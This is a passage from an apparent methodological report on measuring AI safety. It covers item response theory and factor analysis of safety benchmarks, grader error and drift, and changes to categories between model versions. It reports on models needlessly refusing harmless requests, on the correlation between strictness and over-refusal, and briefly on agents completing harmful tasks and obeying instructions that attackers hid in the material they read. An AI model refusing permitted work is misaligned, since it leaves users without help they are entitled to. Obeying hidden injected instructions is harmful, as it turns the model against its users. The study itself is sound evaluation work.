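An evaluator can pool the runs within a category to detect smaller changes, but extra runs cannot replace extra prompts. Fifty runs on each of 200 prompts give 10,000 replies. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.1, the correction that Kaur uses for similar prompts makes those replies equivalent to about 1,700 independent replies.

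Retesting only the prompts that the old version failed would save money but miss new failures. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the particular training run affects which attacks succeed much more than the data does. A successor trained from scratch may therefore fail on prompts that its predecessor handled well.

The full design is practical for a small category. OpenAI's test of sexual content involving minors seems to have about 115 prompts, on which the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant failed once and the June update failed seven times. Running every prompt 50 times on both versions would take 11,500 replies, less than a tenth as many as Xu and Wu collected. This would probably settle whether the June update is worse on those 115 prompts, but a claim about other requests users might make would need more prompts.

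## Whether safety tests measure one trait or several

A total score loses little information if failures on self-harm, hate and weapons always rise and fall together. Researchers have looked for this pattern using two methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. They treat each language model as a person taking an exam and each prompt as an exam question.

### Item response theory

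**Item response theory** explains a table of passes and failures by a hidden trait. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a prompt safely is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of answering safely. If θ is one unit above b, the chance is 88% for a prompt with a = 2 and 62% for one with a = 0.5.

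Nobody can observe θ, a or b, so a program has to estimate them. It begins with starting values for every model and prompt, calculates how probable the actual results would be under those values, and adjusts them until it can't make the results any more probable.

If there is only one trait and a is positive for every prompt, a version with a higher θ is more likely to pass every prompt. Failure rates then fall in all categories, by amounts that depend on difficulty. With a = 1, raising θ from 0 to 1 cuts the failure rate from 50% to 27% on prompts of difficulty b = 0, and from 4.7% to 1.8% on prompts of difficulty b = −3. A rise in one category's failure rate could offset a fall in another's only by chance.

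*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula separately to six safety benchmarks. The θ values ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. They also separated models whose raw scores were bunched near the top. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

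The close match in rankings is weak evidence that safety is a single trait. A fitted θ is effectively a weighted count of passes, so it will closely match a plain count on almost any test. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves warn that safety may not be one trait.

The method's main use was to shorten tests by picking the prompts that give the most information about each model's θ. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. This saves a lot of money if the evaluator only wants the total score. But six prompts can't cover the benchmark's 314 risk categories, so the short test would miss most cases where a new version gets worse in one category and better in another.

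### Factor analysis

Researchers use **factor analysis** to find traits that several tests measure. They infer each unobserved trait, called a **latent factor**, from how results on those tests rise and fall together. The method has four steps.

1. Score every model on every test and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
2. Assume one factor and give each test a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. The predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 predict correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.
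3. Choose the loadings that bring the predicted correlations closest to the real ones.
4. If large gaps remain, add another factor, and stop when a further one explains no more than it would in random data.

The share of variance that one factor explains is the average squared loading, about 65% in this example. Loadings can also be negative, and tests with loadings of opposite sign would cancel in a plain average even if one factor explained all the variance. Finding a single trait would therefore not be enough to justify the usual total.

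### Eight benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 192 models and eight benchmarks with about 5,000 usable prompts. It estimates each model's θ on each benchmark, then applies factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Its error on a standard measure was 0.32, where 0.06 counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor solution passed the usual cut-off on a second measure of fit, and even that one fell short of a close fit on the first. The three factors are:

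- **Refusal strictness**, or how readily a model declines. Three tests of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, lies at the other.
- **Truthfulness**, which links TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with a set of harmful requests called Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm**, which links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a health benchmark called Health-ORSC.

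These names summarise statistical patterns, and the second and third groupings are not obvious from what the tests contain. The count of three traits is also uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted traits directly to the individual answers, one criterion favoured two. They say they can't settle between two and three, but every check they ran rejected a one-trait model.

### When an average helps and when it cancels

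Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so a single number can summarise both fairly well. Each correlates at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which means that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

Suppose an evaluator rescales every test so that the standard deviation between models is 1. The average of two tests that correlate at 0.89 has a standard deviation of 0.97, so it keeps nearly all of the difference between models. If the correlation is −0.7, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.39. A strict model and a permissive one then get similar averages, even though the strict model turns away harmless users and the permissive one helps dangerous users.

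Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard score stops it from cancelling out the other two refusal tests in the average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could then use 25 well-chosen prompts to reproduce the ranking of models on that average with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed average is a worse guide to which model to buy, because it measures strictness and a model scores higher by refusing harmless requests.

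Truthfulness and refusal strictness are nearly uncorrelated (0.01). An equally weighted average of two uncorrelated traits correlates at only 0.71 with each, so it is a mediocre guide to both.

### How general is the trade-off?

Researchers disagree about whether stricter models also refuse more harmless prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless borderline ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relation among 21 open models. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely erred in either direction, while Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models instructions for a simulated hospital robot. They also found no overall relation,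 but a strong one within two model families.

| Study | Models | Correlation between harmful answers and needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | −0.67 to −0.77 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | −0.03 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, all models | 72 | −0.10 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, Claude only | 7 | −0.89 |
| Nakao and Takemoto, Gemini only | 7 | −0.82 |

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe even if the model didn't refuse, so their measure depends less on how strict the model is. In the robot study, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which leaves little variation in that refusal rate to correlate with other measures.

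The Claude and Gemini results are the most relevant here because each family includes successive versions. They suggest that within a family, the gains from caution come with losses in helpfulness, so averaging the two would hide much of the change.

Seven models is a small sample, though. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests for AI agents in its first seven models, but +0.02 with 18 models. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Chance would rarely produce values as strong as those for Claude (p = 0.007) and Gemini (p = 0.023), but Nakao and Takemoto singled out these families after noticing the pattern, so the p-values are too low. Each family also includes models of different sizes and ages.

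Tests of agents seem to have even less in common than tests of chatbots. The median correlation between the benchmarks that Wang, Han and colleagues compared was 0.22. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B completed the smallest share of the harmful tasks, perhaps partly because a small model can do less, but it ranked second from last at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it read.

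### Harm categories within one benchmark

Needless refusal and truthfulness are different in kind from gore or self-harm, so they would be expected to behave differently, as they do. A harder test of whether safety consists of several traits is whether categories of harmful request also separate from each other.

The best evidence that safety tests measure one trait comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The team sent prompts from 18 harm categories, in ten languages, to 61 model configurations, ten times each. The first factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second. The usual minimum for treating a test as measuring one trait is a ratio of 3. On a second dataset, the ratio was only 3.3.

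In simulated data with exactly one trait, the main component explained 24% of the variation when each prompt was run once and 73% when each was run ten times. Running each prompt only once can therefore make noise look like extra traits.

But the 61 configurations came from about 16 models, most run at several randomness settings. Sixteen of the configurations were versions of Grok, with failure rates from 5% to 28%, while Claude's ranged from 2% to 4%. Much of the common factor may just be the gap between Grok and the rest, in which case we could learn little from it about how an update to Claude changes its failures.

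Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached the opposite conclusion about HarmBench. They used 81 models' answers from HELM Safety, whose headline score averages five benchmarks. They fitted each statistical model to 80% of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The best one-trait statistical model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%. Using three traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, raised this to 77%. Using seven traits, one for each harm category, did about as well.

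Copyright correlated less strongly with the other categories (0.34 to 0.64) than they did with one another (often 0.65 to 0.85), probably because reproducing a text depends on what a model has memorised as well as on whether it refuses. With copyright excluded, separating direct requests from contextual ones still improved the predictions, but only from about 75% to 76%.

*BioTIER* (2026) finds a similar result within a single subject, biology. Across 52 models and 542 prompts, it attributes 61% of the variation to how often a model refuses overall. A second pattern separates models by whether they refuse practical or conceptual requests.

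These findings conflict less than they appear to. Models that refuse more harmful requests in one category strongly tend to refuse more in the others, though smaller differences between categories remain. A correlation of 0.75 between two categories means that scores in one explain a little over half of the variance in the other. That is enough to be useful for ranking many models, but not enough for a school that needs to know whether a model's handling of self-harm got worse.

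### Hard categories and separate traits

A large gap between category averages does not by itself show that safety tests measure several traits. Contreras's *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* tested models in ten domains in May and June 2025. Overall, a mean of 73.2% of answers were safe, but the domain means ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. Even the best model overall, Claude Haiku 3.5, passed only 45.5% of the privacy prompts. The overall mean doesn't show these differences, but a single trait would produce the same pattern if privacy prompts were harder for every model.

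Contreras also reports that no two models differed significantly, although their means ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. This is because the statistical test treated a model's ten domain scores as ten noisy measurements of the same thing, so it counted the spread across domains as noise. The published statistics imply that domains account for about 64% of the variation in scores and models for about 15%. Once the domain differences are removed, a gap of about 21 points between two models is significant, and the best and worst models are 34 points apart.

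The remaining 21% could reveal separate traits, because it reflects models doing better or worse in a domain than their own average and the domain's difficulty would predict. Each domain had only about 23 prompts, so chance could explain up to a third of this remainder. Ceiling effects explain some more, since 12 models had perfect scores on misinformation and couldn't differ there. The rest suggests real but moderate differences between the models' profiles.

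Models tested on a benchmark for teenagers' safety show the same mixture of shared and individual weaknesses. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 715 single prompts and 100 longer conversations. It scored replies from −2 to +2, where a negative score means the reply made the risk worse. On 15 prompts about meeting strangers or online contacts in person, every model scored below zero at least nine times. InternLM2.5-20B, which had the best average on single prompts, did so 12 times.

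GLM-4-32B had the best average score in the longer conversations, but it scored below zero in six of the ten where a user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. InternLM2.5-20B scored below zero in only four of those ten, but in six of the ten where the user referred back to something risky said earlier. With ten conversations of each type, such differences between two models could easily be due to chance. Across all 13 models, appeals to a relationship had the worst results (70% negative), but they were not statistically distinguishable from references to earlier risky remarks (62%).

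The shared weakness is the better supported finding, and one trait is enough to explain it. A school would still need to see the category scores, because a good average would not show that the model handles offline meetings badly.

### From many models to successive versions

All these studies compare many models, so their factors describe how those models differ. Much of that difference is between developers. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, though with too few generations for statistical significance. When developers update a model, they start from one they have already tuned, and often want to fix a particular fault. The update could change category scores in ways that have little to do with the differences between developers.

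A strong correlation across models is compatible with the opposite pattern across versions. Suppose that nine tenths of the variation in both self-harm and hate scores lies between families and one tenth lies between versions of the same family. If the two categories correlate at 0.95 between families and −0.5 between versions, the overall correlation is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.805

A researcher with data on many models would conclude that results for self-harm and hate move together, but a customer comparing two versions of a model would more often see one category improve while the other got worse.

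Some evidence suggests that versions behave differently. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, sexual content and hate moved in opposite directions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, though changes in what users asked may partly explain this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that 40-prompt trait tests could not distinguish, including 24 pairs of snapshots or sizes from the same developer. The median pair still differed on 1,052 individual prompts, though some of those results would also differ if one model were run twice.

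A study could close the gap by applying factor analysis to changes instead of scores.

1. Collect at least 100 pairs of successive versions from several developers, and run both versions of each pair on the same prompts with the same settings and grader.
2. Run every version more than once, and compare repeated runs of an unchanged version to measure the noise.
3. Calculate the change in each category for each update, then the correlations among those changes, corrected for noise.
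4. Set some updates aside and predict their category changes from the change in the total alone.

The last step would answer the question most directly. If the predictions were accurate, a buyer could safely infer from the total score how failures had changed in each category.

Such a study would need many prompts per category, because noise pulls measured correlations towards zero. With a 5% failure rate and 200 prompts per category, chance gives each measured change between versions a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the real changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.6, and one trait would look like several. With 1,000 prompts per category, it would appear as about 0.8.

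Researchers could use existing data for a first look at whether stricter refusals and needless refusals rise together from one release to the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have published individual results for the models they tested, which include successive releases of GLM, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi. Those four families provide about 15 updates in total, too few for a factor analysis.

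## Whether the model changed or the measurement did

Suppose a developer reports that an updated model fails less often on gore and more often on self-harm. The update may have caused this, but so may a change in the grader, the category definitions or the test prompts. Even an unchanged grader can produce misleading results if it makes mistakes.

### False alarms in rare categories

A grader might catch 90% of real failures and wrongly flag 2% of safe replies. In a category with a true failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 replies contain 10 failures. The grader would catch 9 of them and also flag about 200 safe replies, so it would report a failure rate of about 2.09%, roughly 21 times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the reported rate would rise only to 2.18%. The reported rate would rise slightly more if the model stayed the same and the grader's false alarm rate went from 2.0% to 2.1%.

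Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula, which for failures is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a grader's errors overstate failure rates below a certain level and understate those above it. For the grader in this example, that level is about 17%. Most safety categories have failure rates well below that, and the lowest rates are overstated the most.

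Suppose the same test has a second category with 10,000 replies and a true failure rate of 5%.

| | Common category | Rare category | Total | Rare category's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 10 | 510 | 2% |
| Reported failures | 640 | 209 | 849 | 25% |

The total is 1.7 times too high, but the rare category's share is more than 12 times too high.

Grader errors distort changes in category rates less than they distort profiles. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.88 here. The direction is right on average, but false alarms add noise. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 420,000 prompts per version with this grader, but only 23,500 with a perfect one.

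An evaluator can also solve the formula for the true rate, a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample. The correction hardly works for very rare failures. Estimating the specificity at 97.9% instead of 98% would make the corrected rate in the rare category negative. Estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 75,000 human-labelled safe replies. Having people read the 209 flagged replies and keep the 9 real failures would take far less work.

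Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal what the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI agents that handle transactions, reports that one grader catches roughly 20% of actual failures and concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

The correction can reverse a comparison if the evaluator estimates the grader's error rates on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In a biology comparison, sharing one set of error rates between models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The same problem could arise with two versions of a model that write in different styles, so each version needs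 its own human-labelled sample.

### Confusion between neighbouring categories

In some tests, the grader decides both whether a reply is a failure and which category it belongs to. Suppose a version has 160 failures on hate, 160 on harassment and 80 on self-harm. A new grader finds the same 400 failures but labels a quarter of the harassing replies as hate, which changes the counts to 200, 120 and 80. The distance between the two profiles is 0.10, and a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.006. An evaluator would report a significant shift from harassment to hate, even though the replies were the same.

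A total depends only on whether the grader recognises failures, while a profile also depends on which category it assigns them to. Profiles can therefore be less reliable than totals, despite being more detailed. A stable total with a shifting profile might mean offsetting changes in the model, but a grader that mixes up categories produces the same pattern. Adding neighbouring categories together is a quick check. Hate and harassment combined account for 320 failures under both graders, so the apparent shift disappears.

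### What graders get wrong in practice

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 replies, each judged separately in four categories. The grader gave the right severity level in 93% of the 5,000 decisions, mainly because most replies were safe. Its published error rates imply these counts of harmful replies:

| | Human labels | GPT-5 grader |
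|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 58 | 47 |
| Hate | 37 | 67 |
| Violence | 33 | 139 |
| Self-harm | 18 | 50 |
| Total | 146 | 303 |

The grader counted twice as many failures as there actually were, including four times as many for violence, but slightly undercounted those for sexual content. The distance between the measured and actual distributions of failures across categories is 0.27. Many of the false alarms were safe replies, such as refusals and advice to seek help in a crisis, that contained alarming words. An update that made a model explain its refusals more fully could therefore raise its measured failure rate.

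Switching graders can change a profile just as much. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three widely used safety graders on the same replies from five models. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of the replies, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%. But on fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% and ShieldGemma 0.2%, probably because none of ShieldGemma's four policies covers fraud. On chemical weapons, LlamaGuard flagged 15.8% and ShieldGemma 33.0%. The distance between these two graders' profiles is also about 0.27, more than the 0.23 between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's hard prompts.

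Grading errors also depend on the kind of prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven graders on Chinese replies in seven categories, using reference labels that came mostly from other language models, with experts checking a sample. On plain prompts, six of the graders disagreed with the reference on fewer than 8% of replies in nearly every category. When the prompts disguised the request, for example with role-play or codes, those six disagreed on 14% to 24% in every category. Even on plain prompts, the seventh grader, PolyGuard, disagreed on 32% of replies about unethical content and 95% of those about violence and terrorism. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests. A developer who adds disguised prompts to a test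 should therefore expect more grading errors as well as more failures.

### When the grader gets an update

Graders are language models, so they have versions too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the grader's assessment of a text on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, b is a constant, and g turns the sum into a final score. An update can change three things:

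- The **origin**, b. Every text moves up or down the scale together, but their order stays the same.
- The **criterion weights**, w. Some texts overtake others.
- The **resolution**, the steepness of g. Texts of different quality get nearly the same score.

The mean can't tell these apart. In this invented example, all three changes raise it from 5 to 6.

| | Old grader | Origin moved | Weights changed | Resolution lost |
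|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Reply 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Reply 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the new scale only starts one point higher, adding 1 to the old scores makes them comparable with the new ones. If the weights changed, no general adjustment can convert the old scores, so the evaluator has to regrade the old replies or keep using the old grader. If the new grader distinguishes less finely between replies than the old one did, evaluators should not use it.

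Zhang and Yang found all three patterns when they had successive versions of open models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which was mainly a change of origin. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, but the mean moved by only 0.11.

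The Gemma result is the most worrying for failure profiles. A safety grader that became stricter on self-harm and more lenient on gore would create offsetting changes in the profile of an unchanged model. Even a change of origin could alter a profile if the grader turns scores into pass or fail, because a stricter cut-off adds the most failures in categories with many borderline replies.

Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 trial gradings on a fixed sample to identify the kind of change before anyone relies on the new grader. The sample may understate the problem. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, 12.5% of decisions at the cut-off changed on the sample, compared with 33% on the full set of proposals. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

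A newer grader is not necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made 18 comparisons between a grader and the next larger or newer model in its family, and found only two significant gains in accuracy. Asking the same grader repeatedly didn't help much either. A majority vote over five answers from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

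When a company rents its grader from another company, the grader may change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes regularly regrading a fixed set of human-labelled replies, called anchors. The product under test can't affect these old replies, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. In Li's experiments, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with an unannounced version change, and in 110 of 120 runs with stricter grading instructions.

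Li also simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. Monitoring each topic separately detected a mild drop, but monitoring all topics together never did, even when the more expensive grader checked 30% of replies. An anchor set for safety should likewise include replies from every failure category, or it could miss a change in grading that affects only self-harm.

### Merged, split and renamed categories

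Besides merging hate with harassment, OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" in the July 2026 GPT-5.6 card without changing the test. Someone matching categories by name might compare an old violence score with a new score on violent illicit behaviour, which comes from a different test. OpenAI's general warning against comparing scores across cards applies here.

Merging categories can lower the total variation distance between two profiles but never raise it, and splitting them has the opposite effect. Merging sexual content with self-harm would reduce the distance between versions A and B from 0.40 to 0.18 and raise the p-value of the chi-squared test from 0.00009 to 0.03. It would also break the tie between the versions' averages over categories, giving A 4.75% and B 5%.

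Splitting a category, by contrast, can raise the distance. A and B each failed on ten fraud prompts. If A's ten were all about romance scams and B's were all about fake invoices, dividing fraud into those two categories would raise the distance from 0.40 to 0.60. Using more categories also makes chance differences larger. For two identical versions with 50 failures each, the average distance would be about 0.16 with five equally common categories and 0.26 with twelve.

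In OpenAI's figures for real ChatGPT traffic, its merger of the hate and harassment categories would modestly reduce the distance between the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 profiles, from 0.10 to 0.08.

If a developer has only merged categories, it can rule out this cause by combining the old counts in the same way. If it has split a category or rewritten a policy, someone has to regrade the old replies under the new definitions.

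### Changes in the test itself

Both versions need to answer the same prompts under the same settings to rule out a change in the test. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one whose software cut off each reply at the first line break. This cut off Qwen3.6 before it gave any answer, and fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

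In a safety test, the same fault could look like a large improvement, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. Yang, Huang and colleagues, for example, count empty replies as safe. Their data contained only three, but an evaluator who sees failures fall sharply in every category should check that the model is still answering.

### Testing the instrument without correct labels

Human labels are not always available, especially in smaller languages. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks that don't need human labels. They tried the checks on a Norwegian test in which one model questions the model under test and another grades the conversation.

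The scores should differ when two models are known to differ in safety. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies from which they had removed the ability to refuse. With reliable questioners and graders, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of its copy at least 89% of the time.

The model under test should also affect the scores more than the questioner or grader does. On a 0-to-1 measure of explained variation, the model under test scored 0.52, the questioner 0.28 and the grader 0.25. Finally, the scores should be stable over repeated runs. On a 100-point scale, a single run for ordinary models was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points of it.

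These checks show that a score responds to the model, but not that it is accurate in each category. A grader that ignored fraud could pass all three. Gautam and colleagues treat any change to the prompts, questioner, grader or settings as creating a new instrument, whose scores can't be directly compared with the old ones.

They also report categories separately. In their example of a public agency choosing a model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis had a lower rate of critical failures than Gemma 3 of the same size (15.3% against 22.8%), but its rate in the language category was 3.8 points higher.

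### Practical controls

The most useful control is to save every reply and run the new grader on the old version's replies. Berriche and colleagues point out that rescoring stored outputs isolates the effect of a change in scoring exactly. Suppose the self-harm failures in 200 replies are as follows:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's replies | 20 | 32 |
| New version's replies | 14 | 24 |

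A reader comparing the old card with the new one would see failures rise from 20 to 24, but they fell when either grader is used for both versions. If the two graders disagreed about the direction, people would have to read the replies.

Developers should also keep the same category definitions, grader version and grader instructions for as long as they want to compare results. When they have to change one, they can publish the old model's results under both the old and new setups, so readers can relate results from before the change to later ones.

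People should label a sample of replies from both versions in every category, including replies that the grader passed, without knowing which version wrote them. If they find no failures in 300 passed replies, the true failure rate among passed replies is probably below 1%, though that could still mean up to 100 missed failures in 10,000. In small categories, people can read every flagged reply. The May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant seem to have had only eight flagged replies between them on sexual content involving minors, so a short review would show whether the apparent rise was a grading error.

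Finally, developers should publish, for each category, the number of prompts they used, replies the grader flagged, flagged replies that human reviewers confirmed, and verdicts the software could not read. In the Chinese study, one grader produced 625 unreadable verdicts on 35,508 replies to disguised prompts. With these counts, readers could test a reported shift themselves instead of guessing the sample sizes from rounded scores.
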